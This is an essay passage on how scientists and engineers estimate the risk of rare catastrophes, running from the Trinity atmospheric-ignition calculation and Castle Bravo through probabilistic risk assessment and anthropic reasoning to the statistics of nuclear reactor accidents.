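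Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that every pair of nuclei that touched would react and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), whatever their speed. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature they considered. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor".

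The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes a passage in which the physicists found it "disquieting" that the factor fell to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. That temperature is more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the core of an exploding fission bomb. A bomb would have to split more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium to heat a ball of air some fifty metres in radius to that temperature. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, contained about six kilograms. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* records that the physicists counted on a further safety factor, because X-rays in a larger fireball would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more of the electrons' energy.

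"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left the question slightly open. It mentioned a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Baum presents this passage as a worry that the physicists set aside when they went ahead with Trinity. But Trinity took place in July 1945, thirteen months before the date on the report. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier version in 1943, which historians know only from references to it, so it is hard to tell how much of the argument existed at the time of the test.

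The fusion rate of nitrogen was still unknown. The Atomic Energy Commission later paid for a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to measure it, and the machine began operating in 1952. For security reasons, nobody told Alexander Zucker, the physicist in charge, why the government wanted the measurements. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured rate was lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so they had erred on the side of caution. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and seawater with about twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen.

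On the night before Trinity, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bess also describes a serious betting pool on the size of the explosion, with guesses from zero to 45 kilotons of TNT. The actual yield was about 22 kilotons. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, briefly thought the air had caught fire because the flash lasted much longer than he expected. The physicists were so sure about the atmosphere, even though they couldn't predict the yield, because ruling out ignition only required showing that one number was smaller than another, while predicting the yield required an accurate number.

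In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any such chance, and no one has found a calculation that produces the number.

### The lithium at Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a serious mistake in another fusion calculation nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954, it tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

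The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium fuses readily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute very little. On the usual account, they overlooked that the very fast neutrons in the explosion would split lithium-7 too, producing extra tritium and releasing another neutron each time. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) re-examined this explanation against the history of the lithium measurements. Whatever the exact mistake, the yield was two to three times the prediction.

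An error of that size would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6. But at temperatures a real bomb could reach, the margin against igniting the atmosphere was much larger. The ignition calculation also used a worst-case value wherever a number was unknown, whereas the bomb designers at Bikini wanted a best estimate. Worst-case values protect a calculation against a badly measured reaction, but not against one that nobody has included. Teller and his colleagues considered the other reactions they could think of, such as nitrogen with hydrogen from steam, but that doesn't prove they thought of every reaction.

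### Weinberg's trans-science

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, called problems like these "trans-scientific." They concern facts rather than values and can be stated in scientific language, but scientists can't answer them because the experiment needed would be impossible or absurdly large.

One of Weinberg's examples was the effect of a small dose of radiation, 150 millirem, on the mutation rate in mice. If the dose raised the rate by half a per cent, researchers would need about 8 billion mice to detect the change with 95% confidence. Another was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Measuring it directly would require building perhaps a thousand reactors and running them for ten thousand years. Häfele's term "hypotheticality" describes much the same problem.

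Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where their science ended. He thought the public had a right to take part in the argument beyond that point, because an expert's opinion there was no longer a scientific result.

Researchers can often break an untestable question into smaller ones and test some of them. Nobody could safely test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but the answer depended partly on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which Zucker measured with a cyclotron. Reactor engineers have taken this approach furthest.

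### Multiplying failure rates

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to count. Analysts first draw an "event tree", which starts with a fault such as a broken pipe and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. They then draw a "fault tree" for each system, tracing its failure back to particular pumps, valves and switches. Multiplying along one branch gives the frequency of one accident sequence. With invented numbers:

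1. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years.
2. The emergency cooling fails once in 100 such breaks.
3. The containment building then fails to hold the radioactive material once in 10 cases.

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

This sequence would therefore happen once in a million reactor-years. Analysts repeat the calculation for thousands of sequences and add up the results.

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power. Rasmussen's team analysed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They expected most meltdowns to harm few people. For a country with 100 reactors, they estimated that an accident would kill a thousand or more people once in a million years, about as often as a meteor would.

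The comparison with meteors drew a lot of criticism. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study greatly understated their uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Reactors have since run long enough to check the study's estimate for core melts, but not its estimate for the worst accidents.

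Multiplying the failure probabilities of safety devices is correct only if the failures are independent, and a common cause can disable several devices together. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, but one failure in ten comes from something that stops both, such as a flood or the same maintenance mistake. They then fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as independent pumps would. A third identical pump would hardly help. When Rasmussen's team did not know how strongly failures were linked, they sometimes took the geometric mean of the best case, independent failures, and the worst, failures that always occur together. Here that would give about one joint failure in 30,000 demands, but this figure is not based on any experiment.

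Each joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. On a freezing morning in January 1986, the cold stiffened both seals, hot gas escaped through one of the joints, and all seven crew members died. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recounts that NASA's managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. It could take much longer to show that an estimate like the managers' was wrong for a reactor's worst accident or a nuclear war.

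Human action is also hard to quantify. Analysts can count how often operators press the wrong button, but it is much harder to estimate how often operators will misunderstand what is happening and switch off working equipment, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Analysts also cannot give a rate for a sequence they have not thought of, so it adds nothing to their estimate of the total risk, just as the lithium-7 reaction added nothing to the predicted yield at Bikini.

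The method is still useful. An assessment can show that one valve accounts for half the calculated danger, and an engineer can replace the valve without believing the total. The method's results are least trustworthy when someone uses a very small total to settle whether a disaster can happen.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg addressed this use of small numbers in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. When a scientist calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, that is the chance if the calculation is right. The overall chance also has to include the possibility that it is wrong:

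P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the safety argument is sound. Suppose that the calculated risk is one in a billion, that one argument of this quality in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if this one did. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation to give one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. Looking for mistakes would help much more.

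An argument can fail because its theory is false, its model leaves something out, or its arithmetic is wrong. More than one scientific argument in a thousand is probably flawed. Journals retract a smaller share of papers than that, but, as Ord and his colleagues point out, many papers with serious errors are never retracted.

The weak point of the formula is the risk if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in a proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge fall. If the risk given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be 500 times smaller, about two in a billion. Nobody can measure the risk given a flawed argument, and it depends on how plausible the danger seemed before anyone produced the safety argument.

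A second argument, based on different evidence, can sharply reduce the total estimated risk. Physicists defended the collider partly with the theory of black holes and partly with the observation that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years. If each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is again one in a thousand, the risk from flawed arguments falls to one in a billion. But two arguments can share a hidden assumption, and if it is wrong, both could fail together. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, summarise a survey of ways to estimate existential hazards, which concluded that no method is perfect and that researchers should use several and be open about the limits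 of each.

### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

People often point to survival as evidence of safety. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, which gave the world two nuclear-armed states, and by 2026 no such states had fought a nuclear war with each other. If the yearly chance of one is p, and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

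p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the "rule of three". For 77 years it gives 3/77, so the record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 4%.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 4% | 4% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%. The difference between 1% and 0.1% matters greatly over a century, but the record barely separates them, since the quiet years are only twice as likely if the risk is 0.1%. It would take about 3,000 quiet years to bring the limit down to 0.1%. The risk also varies from year to year. It was presumably higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in 1995, and an average over quiet years is weak evidence about a future with more nuclear states or different weapons.

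The rule gives a similarly weak limit for atmospheric ignition. Baum counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, including a Soviet test about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, the largest of them all. By themselves, these explosions only rule out a risk above about 1 in 700 per explosion. Physicists are far more confident than that because they understand why the air doesn't burn.

### The anthropic shadow

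Survival may have a deeper flaw as evidence. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so every record we have comes from a history in which people survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name. They argued that people will underestimate the frequency of any disaster that tends to destroy its observers.

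If 1,000 planets like the Earth each had a 50% chance of a nuclear war in their first nuclear century, about 500 would have one. If nine in ten of those wars killed everyone, only 50 of the 500 planets would have survivors. Historians would then remain on 550 planets, the 500 that had no war and the 50 that survived one. If they pooled their records, they would find a war on 50 of the 550 planets and conclude that the risk was 9%, when it was really 50%.

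Critics accept the arithmetic but argue that a quiet record is still evidence. If there were another 1,000 planets where the chance of war was only 1%, about 990 of them would get through the century without one, compared with 500 of the dangerous planets. Someone who looks back on a quiet century without knowing which kind of planet they live on should therefore think they are about twice as likely to be on a safe planet as on a dangerous one. They would reach the same conclusion if wars never killed everyone. Jessica Taylor made this kind of argument in *SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too* (2023).

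The two sides differ over whether survival itself counts as evidence. If we take survival for granted, 91% of the surviving dangerous planets have quiet records and so do 99.9% of the safe ones, so we learn almost nothing from a quiet record. The critics reply that we should count survival as evidence because it was less likely on a dangerous planet. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports them. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, he could not have observed any other outcome, but he can still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. The critics seem right to me about the simple case, though the argument becomes harder if the universe is so large that some observers survive whatever the risk.

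The shadow is also weak for disasters that most people would survive. If only one nuclear war in ten killed everyone, 450 of the 950 surviving planets would have a war in their records, or 47%, close to the true figure of 50%. Even the largest war in the famine study left survivors, so the long peace between nuclear states is fairly ordinary evidence about nuclear war in general, and the dispute matters mainly for wars that would kill everyone.

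In *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a way to estimate the risk of natural disasters that destroy planets. If cosmic accidents often did this, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before an accident could reach them. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's rather late formation to calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that such accidents sterilise a planet less than once in a billion years. Nobody can do the same for a new technology, because it has no comparable history on other planets.

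### How low the bar should be

Price's rule for such dangers is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already work this way. They examine many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home someone with a heart attack is a much worse mistake. Price concludes that those who dismiss a catastrophic risk should bear more of the burden of proof than those who warn of it.

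Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI was already doing. He noted that leading AI researchers disagreed about the danger, and thought the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the human species.

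The physicist Percy Bridgman had applied similar reasoning to the bomb in 1946, before the United States tested one underwater at Bikini. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but told Bethe that to an outsider the case for even the slightest risk of igniting the sea looked very weak. The admiral in charge of the tests assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water. He was right, but his assurance was poor evidence because he was running the tests.

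The obvious worry about Price's rule is that every speculation about how the world could end would deserve attention. If the threshold for attention falls in proportion to the number of lives at stake, and a risk of 1 in 100 meets it when seven astronauts might die, then a risk of roughly 1 in 100 billion meets it when eight billion people might. Hardly any safety argument is reliable enough to show that a risk is below that threshold. With the illustrative numbers used for the collider, the chance that the argument is flawed is enough to leave a risk of one in a million.

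A rule that people should take a risk seriously is open to Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle if it requires them to stop the technology. The rule is much easier to accept if it requires them only to spend some time on the question. Teller's question at first took a few theorists some weeks of work, and later required a cyclotron that was useful for other physics. Because the question was about a definite reaction, Bethe could check it and Zucker could measure the reaction's rate. Nobody can check a speculation that specifies no mechanism, so it seems reasonable to give it lower priority, even if the imagined loss is just as large.

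Price advises listening to experts about new risks, which rules out many idle speculations but settles little when the experts disagree. No bar for taking warnings seriously can help with a danger that nobody has raised. On the usual account, for example, nobody had warned Los Alamos about lithium-7 before the Castle Bravo test.

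## What reactor accidents show about learning

Los Alamos had no warning about lithium-7, but engineers had seen signs of trouble before each of the three best-known reactor accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Power reactors offer the fullest record for testing whether people can learn from a dangerous technology's failures, because they have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years and their failures have ranged from trivial to disastrous.

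### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat, because the fragments of split nuclei go on decaying after the chain reaction ends. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Nobody blocked the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and people nearby received very small doses of radiation.

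According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), few if any reactor engineers would have believed beforehand that operators could misread a stuck valve in this way. But operators had already done so in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. That reactor was running at 9% of full power, and the crew closed a second valve after about twenty minutes. In February 1978 one of the manufacturer's engineers urged the company to tell its customers never to cut the emergency water in these conditions, but thirteen months later the company still had not told them.

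The industry set up its own inspection body within nine months of the accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a long list of reforms in May 1980. Operators got new emergency instructions based on the symptoms they could see, so they no longer had to diagnose the fault first. But the commission did not ask every plant for its own probabilistic risk assessment until 1988, and plants had until 1991 to provide training simulators that matched their own control rooms.

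### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and they had pulled out most of the control rods to raise it. In most Western reactors water slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. At Chernobyl graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them, so boiling made the reaction stronger. The control rods also had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, this graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly raised the power there, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds.

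Soviet engineers knew about both faults. In 1975 a local power surge damaged the fuel in a reactor of the same type near Leningrad, and the investigators recommended changes to reduce the effect of boiling. In 1983 physicists starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the rise in power as the rods went in. The design institute told other organisations about the measurement and promised modifications, but hardly any plant had received them by 1986. The operating rules set a minimum number of rods in the core but included no explanation that the shutdown system could become dangerous below it.

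The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, at first accepted the Soviet account of Chernobyl, which mostly blamed the operators. The group's 1992 report *The Chernobyl Accident* put much more weight on the reactor's design and on the failure to pass on what engineers had learned.

Repairs came fairly quickly after the accident. Within a few years Soviet engineers had redesigned the rods, made them enter the core faster, added fixed neutron absorbers and switched to fuel that made boiling less dangerous. Within five months governments agreed on a treaty on early notification of accidents, and in 1989 plant operators founded a worldwide association for mutual inspection. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000, and Russia still operates several of the same type. In the loop of trial and error described earlier, Soviet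 engineers had completed detection and diagnosis by 1983 but not correction, although they had the technical means to do it.

### Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. About fifty minutes later, waves roughly 14 metres high came over defences designed for less than 6 metres and flooded the generators, the switchboards and most of the batteries. Without power the operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three cores melted over the following days. In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Stover (2014) cited the loss of the generators as an example of a common-cause failure.

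In 2008 the Fukushima plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site. It asked a professional society to study the method but did not build a new wall. It showed the calculation to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. A river flood had already disabled safety equipment at France's Blayais plant in 1999. Stover compares Fukushima with the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre but suffered little damage. Its owner had built it on ground almost 15 metres above the sea.

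After the Fukushima accident, Japan created a new regulator in September 2012 and issued much stricter rules in July 2013. The first reactor restarted under those rules in August 2015. In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force reported four months after the accident. The commission ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places, and nearly all had complied by the end of 2016.

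The important warning is much easier to pick out after an accident. According to earlier research cited in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety. But the warnings before these three accidents were unusually specific. Häfele feared that an accident would depend on some condition that nobody had measured. At Chernobyl and Fukushima, someone had measured or calculated the condition that led to the accident, and the one that led to the Three Mile Island accident had already caused a near miss at Davis-Besse.

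### Fewer accidents, with a heavier tail

Three accidents are too few for useful statistics. The preprint *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) therefore compiles 174 events from 1946 to 2014. It includes any accident at a nuclear energy facility, from uranium mines to waste stores, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage.

The researchers measured severity in dollars, adding up lost property, clean-up, evacuation, lost electricity and fines, plus $6 million for each death. Only 72 of the 174 events had a score on the IAEA's scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Using dollars also let the researchers compare a fire in a turbine hall with a leak of radioactive material. Their main analysis used events that cost at least $20 million, since people tend to report those more completely.

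The number of such events per reactor fell steeply. The trend the researchers fitted starts at about 0.016 events per reactor a year in 1970, or one for every 64 reactors. By 2014 they put the rate at 0.002 to 0.003, or about one event a year in a world fleet of 388 reactors. Much of the fall came soon after Chernobyl, and they could not show any further decline after that. The rate may still have fallen somewhat, though. With roughly twelve events a decade, chance alone would often add or remove three or four, so the researchers could easily have missed a fall of a quarter.

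The sizes of the losses changed too. Before 1980, half the events above $20 million cost more than $283 million. After 1980, half cost more than $77 million, but the largest losses became far larger. For the later period, the chance that an event costs more than x million dollars is roughly

P(cost > x) = (20/x)^0.55

About 28% of events would then cost more than $200 million, 8% would cost more than $2 billion, and 2% would cost more than $20 billion. Each tenfold increase in cost makes an event only about 3.5 times rarer, so the largest accidents account for most of the total cost. In the preprint, Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total. The formula has no finite average without an assumed maximum loss. With Fukushima as the maximum, the fleet would lose about $1.5 billion a year on average. If the maximum were ten times as high, the average would be about $5.5 billion.

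Risk assessments had not predicted this heavy tail. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), compared simulated losses with 99 recorded events and found that the simulations understated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Specialists reply that most assessments cover only normal operation, or only faults that begin inside the plant. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does little to justify quoting the result as the whole risk.

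The researchers also think that a few accidents, which they call "dragon kings", form a separate class because events that pass a certain point run out of control. The evidence for this is thin. Four events stand out on their scale of radiation released, but they had only 15 events above the level where they trusted the data. One of the four is Three Mile Island, which scores 7.9 against Chernobyl's 8.0, although most of what escaped from Three Mile Island was radioactive gas that dispersed without contaminating the ground. In the cost data, the excess of very costly accidents over the general pattern was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

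Wheatley and colleagues (2016) concluded that past reforms had apparently made accidents rarer but costlier. I doubt that the data support this. The reforms after Three Mile Island were mainly American, while the two accidents that dominate the tail of the loss distribution, Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened at Soviet and Japanese plants designed before 1979. Better reporting of minor events after 1979 would also have lowered the typical recorded loss, as Wheatley and colleagues recognise.

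### Twenty-seven years or a hundred and fifty

The preprint became known for its forecast of even odds of another Chernobyl, or something worse, within 27 years. The published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), gave even odds of a Fukushima-scale event every 60 to 150 years. The two figures refer to accidents of different sizes, so the longer interval doesn't mean that the risk had fallen.

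The preprint's 27-year estimate was for an accident as costly as Chernobyl, which it put at $32 billion. Its estimate for one as costly as Fukushima, which it put at $166 billion, was 50 years. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, a newsletter article by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), gave even odds of a $32 billion accident within 30 to 60 years and of a Fukushima-sized one within 65 to 150 years.

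The remaining difference comes largely from reporting a range instead of one pessimistic case. If the yearly chance of an accident is p, the chance of at least one accident reaches 50% after about 0.693/p years. In the preprint, the yearly chance of losses as large as Fukushima's ranged from 0.54% to 1.3%, depending on the assumed accident rate and the shape of the tail. Those chances correspond to about 128 and 53 years, so the preprint already contained most of the later range, but its headline used the high end of the risk.

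By September 2016 the team had also raised its estimate for Chernobyl to $259 billion and its estimate for Three Mile Island from under $3 billion to $11 billion, according to *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016). The new estimate made Chernobyl costlier than Fukushima, so the old forecast for a "Chernobyl-sized" accident no longer matched Chernobyl's estimated cost. A critic published by the Russian political party Yabloko put Chernobyl's cost at $500 billion or more. The model depends heavily on its few largest values, so its forecasts can't be precise when estimates of one of those values vary about fifteenfold. The newsletter article gave the forecasts a standard error of about 50%.

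Other choices affect the results. The third most expensive event on the 2016 list, at $15.5 billion, is a 1995 sodium leak at Tsuruga in Japan that released no radioactive material. Its cost came mostly from a very long shutdown. The preprint's list included Rocky Flats, an American factory for bomb parts, but the later list did not. The researchers searched for English-language newspaper reports, which may partly explain why North America had three times as many events per reactor as western Europe. They acknowledged that their forecasts ignored any improvement since Fukushima, assumed that the fleet would age but stay the same size, and did not count the harm from burning fossil fuels instead.

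### Learning from accidents that did not happen

One way round the shortage of severe accidents is to study precursors, events that went part of the way towards one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979, as Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes. For each event, analysts take the failures that happened as given and use a risk assessment to calculate the chance that the core would have melted. They then add up these chances and divide by the reactor-years of operation:

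core-melt rate ≈ (c1 + c2 + ... + cn) / reactor-years

Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produced three precursors, with chances of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0005 of leading to a core melt. These add up to 0.0125, which gives an estimated rate of about one core melt in 80,000 reactor-years, although no core has melted. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, found that acid had eaten through some 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The commission later estimated the chance of core damage from this and related faults at about 6 in 1,000.

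Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues at ETH Zurich, several of whom had worked on the study of losses, applied the method more widely in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018). They estimated that the core-melt rate in the United States fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and attributed the fall to the modifications and training that followed. For the United States since 1980, they estimated 0.6 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years. For Japan, South Korea and India together, events connected with the 2011 tsunami contributed about 12 per 10,000 reactor-years, and all other events contributed 1.4.

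A hundredfold improvement is much stronger evidence of learning than the plateau in costly events, but it is less direct because it depends on the risk models. The paper reports that the commission's models missed 30% of the important American precursors from 2000 to 2010. For events outside the United States, the researchers converted IAEA severity scores into probabilities, although several of them had earlier criticised those scores as inconsistent. Analysts also disagree about how to count Three Mile Island. The commission gave it a probability of 1 because the core melted, but the valve might have closed on another day.

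The 2018 paper sounds far more reassuring than the earlier ones. Hakner had quoted Wheatley describing the risk of nuclear power as "extremely high", while the new paper put the cost of accidents at about 0.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, similar to renewable energy and several times lower than fossil fuels. But the estimated losses are close. The new estimate was based on one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years and a loss of $100 billion per melt, or $10 million per reactor-year. The preprint's average losses of $1.5 to $5.5 billion a year, divided among 388 reactors, come to between $4 and $14 million per reactor-year. The difference in tone therefore comes mostly from comparing the losses with those from other energy sources.

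*The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* later collected 1,250 events and found that human and organisational factors contributed about as much as technical ones. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, built simplified models that analysts can apply to many plants. The models include faults that can weaken several systems at once and that ordinary assessments usually leave out, such as a poor safety culture.

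*Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) used these tools to attribute 95% of the risk to external factors. It calculated that new designs addressing those factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's fleet. That projection is for plants that mostly don't exist yet. It also fits poorly with the history, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both began inside the plant.

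### How often a core has melted

The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* gives the total operating experience of commercial plants as more than 20,000 reactor-years and counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events in which a core suffered damage. Dividing 20,000 reactor-years by different counts gives these results:

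| What counts | Number | Reactor-years for each |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents, according to the World Nuclear Association | 2 | 10,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | About 6,700 |
| Cores that melted in those three accidents | 5 | 4,000 |
| Any core damage, according to Visualizing Energy | 10 | 2,000 |

*Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, uses a still wider count of 23 accidents, or one for every 642 reactor-years of operation up to that time.

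According to Wheatley and colleagues, international guidelines call for no more than one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years at old plants and one in 100,000 at new ones. At the first rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, with a 32% chance of three or more. Three accidents are therefore compatible with the target for old plants but not with the target for new ones, at which the chance of three or more would be about one in 900. If the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of one in 20,000 had applied everywhere, the chance of three or more would have been 8%, so the study's estimate looks optimistic but not absurd.

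Fukushima can reasonably count as one accident or as three. A single tsunami caused all three core melts, so they are only one independent data point on how often such accidents begin. An estimate of the harm should include all three, because each core released radioactive material.

People also disagree about whether to count accidents at old designs. IMechE's figure of one core melt in 4,600 reactor-years includes the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, where a primitive air-cooled reactor made plutonium for bombs and no electricity. It seems right to leave Windscale out of an estimate for power stations. The case for leaving out Chernobyl is weaker. Western regulators would not have licensed its design, but it was an ordinary commercial reactor in its own country, and the engineers responsible for it had also considered it safe.

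If analysts remove each design from the count after it fails, on the grounds that engineers have since corrected it, the remaining designs will always have a good record. The worldwide average probably overstates the risk for a modernised plant in Sweden. But a history of surprises in other new types of reactor seems more relevant to a new type's first few years than the recent record of mature plants. Old designs are also still in use. GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, counts 415 operating reactors with an average age of about 32 years.

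Industry and government representatives often described Fukushima as a "black swan", a rare event that nobody could have predicted. Shrader-Frechette (2011), in *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events*, objected that these representatives relied almost entirely on industry data. Tepco's own calculation is enough to show that the accident could have been predicted. Whether core melts are rare depends on how many reactors there are. At a rate of one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, 415 reactors would have one about every 16 years.

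No core has melted in a power station since 2011, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that no later accident has exceeded level 4 on the IAEA's scale. But the world's reactors have run for only about 6,000 reactor-years since then. Even if safety had not improved, the chance of no core melt in that time would be about 41%.

The number of reactors is also likely to grow. According to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026), China operates 61 reactors and is building nearly 40 more, while the United States aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050. Even if every reactor met the target for old plants, a fleet of a thousand would have a core melt about once a decade.

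### Outages, inspectors and building costs

The clearest evidence of learning concerns minor failures. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied unplanned outages at American plants before and after Three Mile Island. They used the length of each reactor's runs to estimate the chance, at each point in a run, that it would soon be forced to stop, and found that this chance fell after the accident. Outages are a crude measure of danger, because many have trivial causes and a cautious operator may stop a reactor sooner than a reckless one. The study also had no comparable group of plants exempt from the reforms that followed the accident, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reforms from that of growing experience.

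One reform was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American utilities founded in December 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. A bad grade raises the owner's insurance premium, and chief executives hear one another's grades at private meetings. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competitors cooperated so closely because, after Three Mile Island, each company believed that another accident at any plant could close them all.

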